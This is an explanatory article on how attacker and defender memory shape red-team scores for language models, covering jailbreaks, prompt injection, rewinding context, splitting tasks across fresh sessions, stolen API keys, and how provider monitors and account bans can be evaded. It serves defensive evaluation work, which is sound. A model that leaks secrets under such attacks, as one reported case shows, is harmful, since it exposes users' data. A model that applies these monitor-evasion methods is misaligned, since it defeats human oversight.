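# Memory asymmetry between attackers and defenders in multi-round red-teaming of language models

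## What each side remembers in a red-team test

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. To red-team a language model, a person or a second model writes messages meant to draw out something the developer has forbidden, such as weapon instructions, a customer's card number or an approval the rules do not allow. The tester counts how often this works, and developers and researchers treat the count as a measure of how well the model follows its rules.

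The count also depends on how the tester set up the test. Most attackers get more than one try. In many tests, the attacker reads each failure before writing the next attempt, while the model answers every attempt as if it were the first. Memory asymmetry is any difference between what the attacker and the defender retain from earlier attempts. A tester can widen or remove it with a few lines of code.

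### Attacks, attempts and scores

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak in its glossary as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get around the restrictions on its output. Prompt injection exploits the way people build applications on top of models. The builder writes trusted instructions, called the system prompt, and combines them with less trusted text in the model's input. That text may come from the user. In indirect prompt injection, it comes from a web page, email or document that the attacker has altered and the application later reads. Injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so nothing reliably marks an order inside an email as content rather than an instruction.

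A turn is one message and its reply inside a conversation that the defender can see. A session is one such conversation with its own context, so a new session starts with none of the earlier messages. A round is one attempt after which the attacker may learn something, whether or not the defender sees the attempts before it. An episode is a series of linked rounds aimed at one goal. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) call an episode a battle in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios for models that work as agents. A battle runs for up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success.

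The judge is the program or model that decides whether an attempt worked. Jain and colleagues use fixed checks on the output. For example, in a scenario where the defender drafts replies to support tickets, any draft that contains a certain referral code counts as a success. Other testers give the reply to a language model, which returns a yes or no, or a grade for harmfulness. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack outputs with different judges in *MT-JailBench*, measured success changed substantially.

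The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of episodes in which the attacker gets a prohibited output at least once. It means little without the number of attempts allowed, and the usual shorthand, ASR@k, does not specify what k counts. Jain and colleagues use ASR@15 for success within 15 linked rounds of one episode. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, use ASR@5 for success in at least one of five independent runs, each with up to 20 queries to the target, for a total of up to 100 queries.

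In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the same models scored 0 to 1% after one round and 8 to 17% after fifteen. The rise could come from memory, from the fourteen extra tries, or from both.

### A model keeps nothing between calls

A language model computes each reply from its fixed weights and the text in the current request, and retains nothing from the exchange afterward. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's equivalent guide calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The model seems to remember a chat because the application resends the whole transcript each time.

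Both companies will also store the transcript for the developer. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a conversation on its servers, so later requests carry only the new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last use. OpenAI offers a lasting conversation object, or a reference to the previous response, and saves responses for 30 days by default. These features change where the transcript is stored, but the model works the same way. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain as input because the model has to read it again.

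The defender has memory only if somebody builds it. A tester who sends each attack prompt in its own request has chosen, perhaps without noticing, a fresh-session defender, meaning a model that meets each round in a new session. Whoever assembles the message list also controls what the model can take into account. An attacker with direct access to the interface can delete a refusal before sending the next message. The attacker can also make up earlier assistant messages, since Anthropic's guide notes that the developer can write these instead of Claude. An attacker who types into somebody else's chat application can do neither unless the application allows it.

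### Notation

Write g for the attacker's goal. In round t:

- the attacker writes a message xₜ from g and its own record Aₜ₋₁;
- the defender answers yₜ from xₜ and its own record Dₜ₋₁;
- the judge returns a score sₜ, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An attacker with full history has every earlier message x, reply y and score s, so Aₜ₋₁ = {(x₁, y₁, s₁), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)}. A persistent-session defender has the earlier messages and replies in its context, so Dₜ₋₁ = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)}. For a fresh-session defender, Dₜ₋₁ is empty in every round. D excludes the system prompt, which is sent with every call. An episode succeeds within k rounds if sₜ = 1 for some t ≤ k.

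Memory asymmetry means that the attacker and defender remember different things. Under a strict reading, almost every adaptive test is asymmetric, because usually only the attacker receives the scores. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker also receives the value that the judge's check extracted from the reply, which is a fairly strong hint. The larger differences are in which messages and replies each side remembers.

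### Four cases and one password

Give the attacker a history or withhold it, and let the defender start afresh or keep the session, and there are four cases.

| | Fresh-session defender | Persistent-session defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with history | A grows, D stays empty | A and D both grow |
| Attacker without history | A and D both stay empty | A stays empty, D grows |

To illustrate the difference, suppose a system prompt tells a model to keep the made-up password "copper-teapot" secret, and the attacker has three rounds. This set-up follows Gandalf, a public game that Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues used to study such attacks in *Gandalf the Red* (2025). The game has been online since May 2023, and its players have sent more than 40 million prompts and password guesses. The replies below are invented to show the mechanics.

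In the first setup, the attacker remembers earlier rounds and the defender starts a new session each time. In round 1 the attacker asks for the password outright, and the defender refuses. In round 2 the attacker, having read the refusal, disguises the request by asking for a poem whose lines start with the letters of the secret word. The defender refuses again and explains that it cannot spell the word out in any form. The attacker has now learned that direct requests fail, and so does anything that mentions a secret. In round 3 it asks for a help page with a realistic login example taken from the current configuration. The defender has no record of the earlier attempts in its context, and it writes a help page that includes the password, "copper-teapot".

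In one scenario from Jain and colleagues, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains another user's (synthetic) password. In round 2 of one episode, the attacker asked for help testing a parser for database connection strings. The defender, Claude Opus 4.6, first said that it could not share credentials from another user's session. It then explained how to encode special characters and printed the protected password in plain text as an example.

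If the session stays open and the attacker is unchanged, the first two rounds go the same way, but in round 3 the defender's context contains a direct request for the password and a poem meant to spell it. The help page now looks like a third attempt to get the password, and the defender refuses. Against this defender, a good attacker would have used the first two rounds for innocent talk about documentation, so that the login example arrived as the natural next step. Because the best strategy depends on D, Jain and colleagues wrote separate attacker instructions for the condition in which the defender retains the dialogue.

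An attacker without history, facing a fresh-session defender, asks outright in round 1 and gets a refusal. It starts each later round with no record of the earlier ones, so it will probably ask outright again in rounds 2 and 3, in slightly different words if its sampling is random. The three attempts are separate draws from the same distribution, so any success is due to chance rather than learning. A static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts collected before the test, also belongs in this cell because its prompts may vary a great deal but none of them responds to a reply. This case is an essential baseline because it shows the effect of extra attempts alone.

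The remaining case pairs an attacker without history with the persistent defender. The attacker has written all three messages in advance: a question about how login pages work, a request for a sample page, and a request to fill in the sample from the configuration. It sends them in order, regardless of the replies. If the defender refuses in round 2, message 3 still arrives and refers to a sample page that does not exist. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to produce plans of this type, which need no access to the victim's replies. Such an attacker's record contains its own plan but nothing the defender wrote. Zhang and colleagues call this offline prompt generation, and three of the five attacks they analyze use it. However, all three also revise a prompt when a turn fails, so some feedback still enters A.

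Researchers have not covered the four combinations of attacker and defender memory evenly. Jain and colleagues tested the attacker with history against both persistent and fresh-session defenders, but the attacker without history only against fresh sessions. Other work, such as SEMA, tests a persistent defender against an attacker that cannot see replies, but uses different models and goals. The simplest password games use fresh sessions. In the version of *Gandalf* used in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), each game consists of one attack, one response and one guess at the password.

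### Multi-turn attacks and multi-round attacks

Multi-turn and multi-round attacks differ in what each side has to remember, though papers often use the terms interchangeably. In a multi-turn attack, both sides see the same conversation, and the attack works through it. Zhang and colleagues use a single history, Hₜ₋₁, in their formulas. The target answers from this history, and the attacker can use it to write the next prompt. Early messages set up a harmless framing, and the model may have accepted parts of that framing by the time the request becomes openly harmful. Crescendo, which escalates gradually within one conversation, is a well-known example. A multi-round attack doesn't need a shared conversation. In PAIR, an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak using the target's feedback, and only the attacker has to remember the earlier versions.

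Wiping the defender's context helps a multi-round attacker by removing evidence that would expose the attack. It hurts a multi-turn attacker, who depends on the framing in that context. Whether a persistent session protects a model may therefore depend on the attack, and needs to be tested experimentally.

Titles don't reliably show whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* has "Multi-Turn" in its subtitle, but its default defender gets a new session every round. Many attacks also mix continued conversations with resets. Zhang and colleagues give each attack a flow-control component that can advance, retry the current turn, roll the conversation back to an earlier point, or stop. A rollback removes part of the conversation from the defender's memory, and the designer must decide whether to remove it from the attacker's too.

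Novikova and colleagues build their method on that decision. When a turn fails to raise the judge's risk score, their attacker deletes the exchange from the conversation the target sees, but keeps a note of what it tried and why it failed. They call this "asymmetric memory" and contrast it with earlier multi-turn attackers, which work from the same history as the target. The contrast is fair for attacks within one conversation, but an attacker that opens a new session for each attempt has the same advantage without deleting anything.

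### Where memory can sit

A and D can be transcripts, as the notation suggests, but they don't have to be. In Jain and colleagues' setup, the attacker keeps its prior inputs, the defender's responses and the scorer's feedback in full, so its record grows with every round. Novikova and colleagues instead use a summary of bounded size. After each attempt, a separate model rewrites the summary to record what the attacker tried, what went wrong and which directions remain open.

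An attacker can also store general lessons in a strategy library that persists after the episode ends. In *ACEA* (2026), an arena that pits attacking programs against defending ones, the attacker builds up a strategy memory over thirty rounds against one defender. The experimenters wiped this memory before each new pairing. Otherwise, later defenders would have faced a more experienced attacker than earlier ones, and the scores would have depended partly on the order of play.

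Memory in trained weights is harder to see. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop that takes four goals, writes twelve attacks for each, scores all 48, updates the attacker's weights once and reloads the attacker for the next pass. The paper calls each pass a round, but it is a training cycle, not a round in the sense above. After the reload the attacker's context is empty, but its behavior has changed. *GPT-Red* (2026) shows how much training can change an attacker's behavior. Early in training the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions, and later it wrote novel and complex attacks. In one test the trained attacker worked through ten tasks with a set-up that carried lessons from one attempt to the next, so it had memory in both its weights and its notes, and clearing the notes would have left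 the memory in its weights.

Human attackers bring experience that testers can't erase. A Gandalf player reaches the hardest level after beating the easier ones, and by then knows what tends to work. Pfister and colleagues shuffled the order of the three middle levels, which at least spreads that experience evenly across the defences being compared.

The nearest place for the defender to keep a memory is the conversation, the D of the four cases. A counter outside the model can add to that memory. Pfister and colleagues study one defence that counts flagged prompts and blocks the whole session once the count reaches a limit. This defence is stateful, meaning that its decision on a query depends on a record of earlier queries, and it works even if the model sees none of them.

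A provider can keep such a record for each account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers. It notes that providers have long flagged individual accounts with unusual queries. A capable attacker responds by spreading the work over many accounts so that each one looks ordinary.

The provider, however, still sees every query from every account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that matches each new request to clusters of similar earlier requests from all users. When a cluster looks suspicious enough, the monitor passes the related transcripts to a language model, which reads them together. The paper cites a campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers split their operation into small, innocent-looking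 tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic later recognised the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In a system like this, the model that answers may start every session with no memory of earlier ones while the service around it retains most of what it has seen, so D has to describe the whole defending system.

Finally, the defender's memory can be stored in an updated model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attacker and defender in alternation, with one frozen while the other learns. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares a defender that gets a training update after every second attacker update, twelve in all, with one that stays frozen throughout. Even with an empty context, the updated defender can answer a new prompt differently because of attacks from weeks or minutes before, and no transcript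 of the session would show why.

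## Deciding what each side would remember in deployment

A red-team score is evidence about a deployment only if the test gave each side roughly the memory it would have there. So the first step, before choosing a model or an attack, is to write down what the real attacker and service would remember.

Five entries are enough for most cases. One is the feedback the attacker gets after a failed attempt, which determines its record A. Another is the number of attempts it can make before anyone notices, which sets the number of rounds, k. The other three describe the defender's record D, which may be stored in the model's context, in a file on the account, or in logs covering all of the provider's customers.

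The number of attempts is the hardest entry to fill in. Providers have good reason to keep their thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew that the tenth flagged request triggers a review would stop at nine. An outside tester usually has to assume a limit, and should report the attack success rate at several limits so that readers can use the one that fits their case.

### What providers keep

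Most safety classifiers now in use judge one request at a time and retain nothing from earlier ones, according to Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. But a single request can contain a whole conversation. Google has deployed activation probes in Gemini, its main language model. These small classifiers read the model's internal activations as it processes an input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such probes on multi-turn conversations as well as single prompts. A probe that reads the whole conversation can detect an earlier refusal, but only while that refusal is still included. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they present the probes as something to combine with user-level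 measures.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several such measures. Classifiers run alongside the conversation, and when one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Its staff also investigate patterns of violations on an account and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. The company also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups.

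OpenAI has trained a model to use part of the account record. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For such a user, D can be as small as a single flag, because the model can respond differently after earlier attempts without a transcript of them.

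Other monitoring runs offline, after the model has replied. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors customers who let Claude operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so a model can read them together, usually for a single user. It then writes a report on the overall pattern and rates the harm. Human reviewers check the worst cases against the original text and can issue warnings or bans. The method can catch someone running a click farm, whose individual requests to press a button look like ordinary software testing.

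Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is a system that groups similar conversations across users and has a model describe each group without private details. Sumers and colleagues write that Clio gives a broad view of many users, while their own method examines individual users in depth. Both methods need stored data. The commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model when it came out.

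An episode counts toward the ASR from its first success, so offline monitoring lowers the ASR only when it acts before then. A ban an hour later doesn't change the result, though it can still help considerably against an attacker who needs fifty answers. To capture that benefit, a tester has to measure something other than the first success.

### Claims about a model and claims about a service

A model claim is about how often the weights alone produce something they shouldn't in a given context. A service claim also covers the classifiers, account rules, staff and logs around the model, so the two claims can report very different failure rates and both be true.

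Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provides the clearest illustration. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a claim about the model in one holds for the other, but a claim about the service does not. In one test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade to plant instructions in coding tasks. The attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time. However, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier had diverted most of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked.

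A customer deciding whether to buy the product should look at the 9.26% rather than the 369 requests, because the 9.26% measures what the product did. That figure would be little use to a researcher studying the Fable 5.1 weights, who has only the 369 requests. Those requests are a skewed sample because they are the ones the classifier let through.

Developers often state which kind of claim they are making. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards and warns that the tests measure one layer of its defences. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests without real-time probes or offline monitoring. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests on the bare API, and to 99.53% on claude.ai with a near-final version of the product's system prompt. The failure rate fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, so even a system prompt is enough to make results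 for a product differ from results for the bare model.

Testers disagree about how useful a fresh-session result is when a service monitors its accounts. One objection is that the test overstates the risk because its attacker can fail fifty times without consequences, while on a real service those failures would accumulate in one account's record and might get it suspended. Similarly, Anthropic calls the 200 attempts per scenario in its own prompt-injection tests a deliberately permissive threat model, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

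The fresh-session test is fair to the model, which starts each new session with no memory of earlier ones. A developer who wants to know how well the model's training holds up should test it that way. Even for the service, a ban costs the attacker only the price of a replacement account, and some attackers don't need to open one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from businesses they had broken into and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic picks its case studies for being notable, so three weeks is not a typical delay, but the case shows that a defence based on accounts can fail for that long.

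A fresh-session result is therefore enough to support a claim about the model. To support a claim about the service, the tester should also measure how much the account rules hinder an attacker, instead of assuming that they would have stopped the attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and this one concerns a hypothetical developer whose safeguards include identity checks, classifiers and bans.

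In the developer's main evaluation, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them keep their accounts. It also adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate to account for methods that are illegal to test. Clymer and colleagues split the work this way because real bans would leave the main team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results noisier.

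They then treat the safeguards as a delay. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) the total time spent evading safeguards to get r of them answered. If p_pre(t) is the chance that a project succeeds after t days with the unguarded assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with the guarded one, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose a project needs 30 answers and an attacker can get 10 a day, so the work would take three days without safeguards (these numbers are made up). If finding jailbreaks adds 12 days and replacing banned accounts adds 5, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 20 that it would have had on day 3 without safeguards. A fresh-session test can measure the 12 days spent finding jailbreaks, but not the 5 spent replacing accounts.

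This approach suits misuse that takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work, and they acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few requests could do serious harm. If a single answer is enough, an account ban mostly punishes the attacker afterward, and the fresh-session ASR is close to the number that matters for the service too.

### A user of a chat product

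The user of a chat product sees every reply, including the wording of refusals, and sometimes the product reveals more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the web interface and apps notify users when a classifier passes their request to the weaker Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets this notice knows that the classifier fired, which is more useful than knowing only that something went wrong.

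The model's context holds the current conversation, and the user can empty it by opening a new chat, so the attacker partly controls what the defender remembers. After a flat refusal, a sensible attacker starts again. After a promising partial answer, it stays and builds on what the model has already accepted. A test that resets the model every round prevents the attacker from building on earlier answers, and one that keeps a single session open prevents it from starting again. A test that matches the product lets the attacker keep its full history and open a new chat whenever it likes.

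New chats also let an attacker divide up a task. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company that Anthropic hired, tried to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In one session, on the 2021 Log4Shell flaw, the testers had Fable 5.1 write some of the components as separate, harmless-looking jobs in new conversations, and run the script that combined them. A weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. No single conversation contained the plan, but a record of the whole account would have contained most of the pieces.

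That record gives a chat provider its best chance of noticing an attack. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical service temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and finally bans the account. The tester can imitate this by logging each request that would have raised a flag and reporting the attack success rate at, say, 5, 20 and 100 flagged requests. The test should use the product's own system prompt, because the prompt made a large difference on claude.ai.

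### An API customer who supplies the message list

A customer who calls the model through the API can edit the conversation history that serves as its memory, as the attack by Novikova and colleagues does when it deletes failed turns. A classifier that judges the conversation reads the same edited version. The customer also gets feedback at least as good as a chat product gives, since the full reply arrives in a form that a program can process. The Decoder reports that, for Fable 5, the API by default blocks a request that trips a classifier, whereas the apps pass it to another model.

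However, deleting a refusal from the message list does not delete it from the provider's logs, because the refused request and its reply already passed through the provider's servers in an earlier call. If the provider retains data, it can see an odd series of near-identical conversations that keep returning to the same point. The account record then includes refusals that are missing from the context, whereas the two largely overlap for a chat user who stays in one conversation.

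In an internal Anthropic test that fits this case well, a "rewind-attacker" model without safety training plays a human red-teamer seeking help with cyberattacks. It gets 400 calls to the safeguarded model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's directory and contacting a control server, and an automated check tests whether the attacker achieved it.

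A budget of 400 calls seems realistic. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours of work, or about 88 an hour, and at that pace 400 calls take less than five hours. The thieves with the stolen key had three weeks. A monitor that summarizes each day's traffic overnight would be too late to stop a five-hour attack. A stolen key also makes the account record misleading, because most of the history is the legitimate owner's, and the provider has to shut down that owner's account to stop the thief.

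The matching test gives the attacker full history and lets it rewind or edit the context. Every call should count toward k, including those the attacker later deletes. Novikova and colleagues count deleted calls, which would also appear in the provider's logs. A tester who allows only complete, fresh sessions is testing a weaker attacker than the API permits.

### A third party who plants instructions

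An attacker who plants instructions in an email or web page may never see a reply. If the instructions were to forward messages, the attacker learns that the attack worked when the messages arrive. If none arrive, the attacker can't tell whether the model refused, a filter removed the text, or nobody opened the email.

The attacker can rehearse, though, by subscribing to the same product, sending the email to its own inbox and asking the assistant for a summary. This splits the attack into two phases with different memory. During rehearsal, the attacker gets full feedback and can make many attempts, each in a fresh session. At delivery, it sends the finished text and gets almost no feedback.

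The defender's side divides in the same way. When the attack is delivered, the context contains the victim's task and whatever the assistant has read, but no trace of the rehearsals. The account belongs to the victim, so banning it would make no sense. Only the account used for rehearsal has a suspicious history, and an attacker can avoid creating one by practising on a model it runs itself and hoping the attack transfers. The remaining defences are checking content as the assistant reads it, as Anthropic does by running probes on tool results before Claude acts on them, and matching similar text across a provider's customers.

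Published tests count the attempts differently, and the choice can turn a small number into a large one:

- OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection averages over the defender's queries. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.
- Gray Swan's benchmark, which both companies use, estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Anthropic reports a chance of 0.1% for Fable 5.1 with a single attempt, rising to 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra with fifteen.
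- Gray Swan's Shade attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The 9.26% of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 were spread over 31 scenarios, so the same run can be reported as 9% or 78%. With Anthropic's injection probes switched on, the figures were 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

Older results show the same effect. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

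The benchmark's k = 15 also differs from the 15 linked rounds in Jain and colleagues' experiments because its attacks come from a fixed list of about 1,800, collected in public competitions, so no attempt builds on an earlier failure. The two companies' scores also need care because they are service claims about different sets of safeguards. Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard blocking classifiers but without protections specific to injection, whereas OpenAI describes the Astra version as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint".

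For most injection attacks, k = 1 is the natural setting at delivery, because the attacker has one text and little feedback. The number of victims then replaces the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, reaches every agent that summarizes it. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker would expect to compromise about one agent per thousand. The successes may well cluster, because copies of one model tend to respond similarly to the same email, so the email is more likely to fail nearly everywhere or work in many places.

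Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practice directly on the test scenarios or make hundreds of attempts at each, as Shade can. This is persuasive for a company's private agent, which has its own tools and instructions. It is less persuasive for a mass-market assistant that anyone can subscribe to, because the attacker can practice on something close to the real target and is mainly missing the victim's task and data.

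The tester can reproduce both phases by letting an adaptive attacker practise on one set of tasks, fixing its best attack text, and scoring that text once on tasks the attacker has never seen. Anthropic's browser test is similar in one respect, because its attacks were first generated against a related model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied to newer models. The 200-attempt score on familiar scenarios is still worth reporting as a stress test.

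### An assistant with long-term memory

Some assistants save information from one session and load it into later ones, so opening a new chat does not empty D. Whether this helps the defender depends on what the assistant saves.

A memory built for convenience would store the user's job, projects and preferences. It might keep the statement "I run security tests for a bank" and drop the three refusals that followed. The attacker would then start each new session with its cover story already in the assistant's notes. Injection also becomes more serious, because if the assistant saves an instruction planted in an email as a note, the instruction can return in later sessions even after the email is gone.

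A memory built for safety would store signs of risk. OpenAI describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations. It tested Astra with this safeguard on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where no single message may reveal the user's intent. The same design could in principle connect three requests refused on Monday to an innocent-looking one on Thursday, but OpenAI's tests concern people at risk and do not measure resistance to a determined red-teamer.

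The tester needs to find out which kind of memory the product has, and whether the user can read it, edit it or switch it off. If the user can read the memory, the attacker can use it as feedback. If the user can clear it, the attacker can start again with no remembered history whenever that is useful. The defender then has only what it would have in an ordinary chat product, plus whatever the provider holds on the account.

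A matching test uses one account per episode, leaves memory on, and opens a new session every round. The attacker should be free to spend early rounds on harmless conversations that plant useful notes. The tester has to wipe the account between episodes, or friendly or suspicious notes from one attack will carry over to later ones. Running the same attacks with memory off shows how much of the attack success rate is due to memory. An attacker can make about as many attempts before anyone notices as on any chat account, unless the provider also has a safety memory, in which case even widely spaced attempts may be counted together.

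### Open weights on private hardware

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private. An attacker can then see its weights and activations as well as its replies. GCG, an attack that Sabolić and colleagues describe, uses this access to optimize a string of text that it appends to the request. The attacker can also write the system prompt, insert text as if the model had written it, delete any part of the context, or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

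With an open-weight model, no provider can notice attacks, keep logs or ban accounts, so attempts are limited only by the attacker's electricity and patience. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, which relies on safeguards around an API. Without those safeguards, a claim about the model is also a claim about the deployment, so a developer who plans to release weights can't discount a bad fresh-session score by pointing to monitoring.

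The matching test gives the attacker full history, a context it can edit at will and a very large budget. Even then, a test that uses only prompts gives a lower bound on what a determined user could get, because the user could also retrain the model. A company that hosts open weights for its own customers, however, can log, classify and ban like any other provider, so its deployment belongs with the chat or API cases.

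Open models matter for closed services too. Sabolić and colleagues note that attackers can develop an attack on a system they control and then use it on one they don't, and that researchers have shown this for jailbreaks and safety classifiers. An attacker who practises this way reaches the closed service with experience from many attempts, none of which appear on their account there. To include this possibility, a tester should let the attacker prepare on an open model before the first counted round.

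### The five cases side by side

| Deployment | Feedback to the attacker | Attempts before anyone notices | Model's context | Account record | Provider record | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Replies, refusals, sometimes a classifier notice | Unknown; depends on flags and how fast reviewers act | Current chat, until the user opens a new one | Flags, warnings, bans | Patterns across users | Attacker with history and a "new chat" action; product's system prompt; ASR at several limits on flagged requests |
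| API customer | Full replies and block messages | Hundreds within hours; weeks with a stolen key in one case | Whatever the client sends, with refusals removed if it likes | Every call, including deleted exchanges, if the provider retains data | Patterns across keys | Attacker with history that can rewind and edit; every call counts toward k |
| Planted instructions | Full in rehearsal; little or none at delivery | Many in rehearsal; one or a few per victim | The victim's task and the planted text | Rehearsals on the attacker's account; delivery on the victim's | Similar text reaching many customers | Adaptive practice, then one frozen attack on unseen tasks; a many-attempt score as a stress test |
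| Long-term memory | Replies, and perhaps the saved notes | As for chat; fewer if safety signals carry over | Current chat plus saved notes | Notes, flags, safety signals | As for chat | New session each round on one account with memory on; wipe between episodes; repeat with memory off |
| Private open weights | Everything, including the model's internals | No limit | Whatever the attacker writes | None | None | Attacker with history, editable context and a very large budget; retraining tested separately |

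## Reading published single-turn, multi-turn and adaptive results

Most people meet a red-team score as a single percentage in somebody else's paper or in a news story. To compare it with another score, or with a deployment, they need to know five things about the test:

- What did the attacker remember? It may have had nothing, the current conversation, notes from earlier targets, or weights trained against this one.
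- What did the defender remember? In most published tests this is either nothing or the current conversation.
- How many attempts did the attacker get, and what counted as one? An attempt can be a message, a whole conversation, or half an hour of a person's time.
- Who or what attacked? A fixed list of prompts and an experienced professional can get very different results from the same model.
- Who or what judged? Zhang and colleagues have already shown that a change of judge alone can move the score.

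### The 2024 human study

In 2024, developers mostly tested defences with automated attacks that put everything into one message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defences through a chat interface. They published the successful attacks as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks.

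The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. All four defences protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. Up to three people separately tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each, with no limit on messages. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three defences they could download.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Humans |
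|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The headline claim fits LAT and CYGNET but not RR or DERTA. Human attackers succeeded well under 70% of the time against RR, and DERTA was already failing on two thirds of the requests before any human tried. CYGNET is a closed product, so its zero attack success rates come from its developers' paper. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those rates directly with the human figure because the system prompts may have differed.

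The judging was fairly strict. A human reviewer had to approve each success, and GPT-4o then rejected 6 to 12% of the approved conversations, so the human scores are probably a little low.

It is harder to determine what each side remembered. The defender saw the current conversation, but the attackers could restart it or go back to an earlier message. RR answers in gibberish when it detects harmful content, and the red-teamers reported that one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. One of them used a first conversation to find out which words triggered the defence, then started over with that knowledge. Although the study is known for multi-turn attacks, this was a multi-round attack against a fresh session. Another red-teamer suspected that LAT retained exchanges that were supposedly gone, and asked harmless questions on topics such as sheep in New Zealand to separate attempts.

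About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the extra turns caused the success, because nobody asked the same people to try with a single message. Li and colleagues suggest that experiment as future work.

The interface can affect the success rate measured against CYGNET. On its public chat page, the defence ended the conversation once it fired, but attackers using the API could continue. The 70.4% counts only successes from before the defence fired, and including later ones raises it to 77.5%.

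### Automated attacks within one conversation

Human red-teamers are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate their work. In *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025), the attacker is a language model, Grok-3-mini. It disguises a harmful request, reads the target's reply, and writes a follow-up in the same conversation if the attempt failed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five.

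Both sides remember the conversation here, but the attacker also keeps a file of which framings and settings worked and uses it in later runs. An attack on a new request can therefore benefit from attacks on earlier ones, while the target starts each conversation with no memory of previous conversations.

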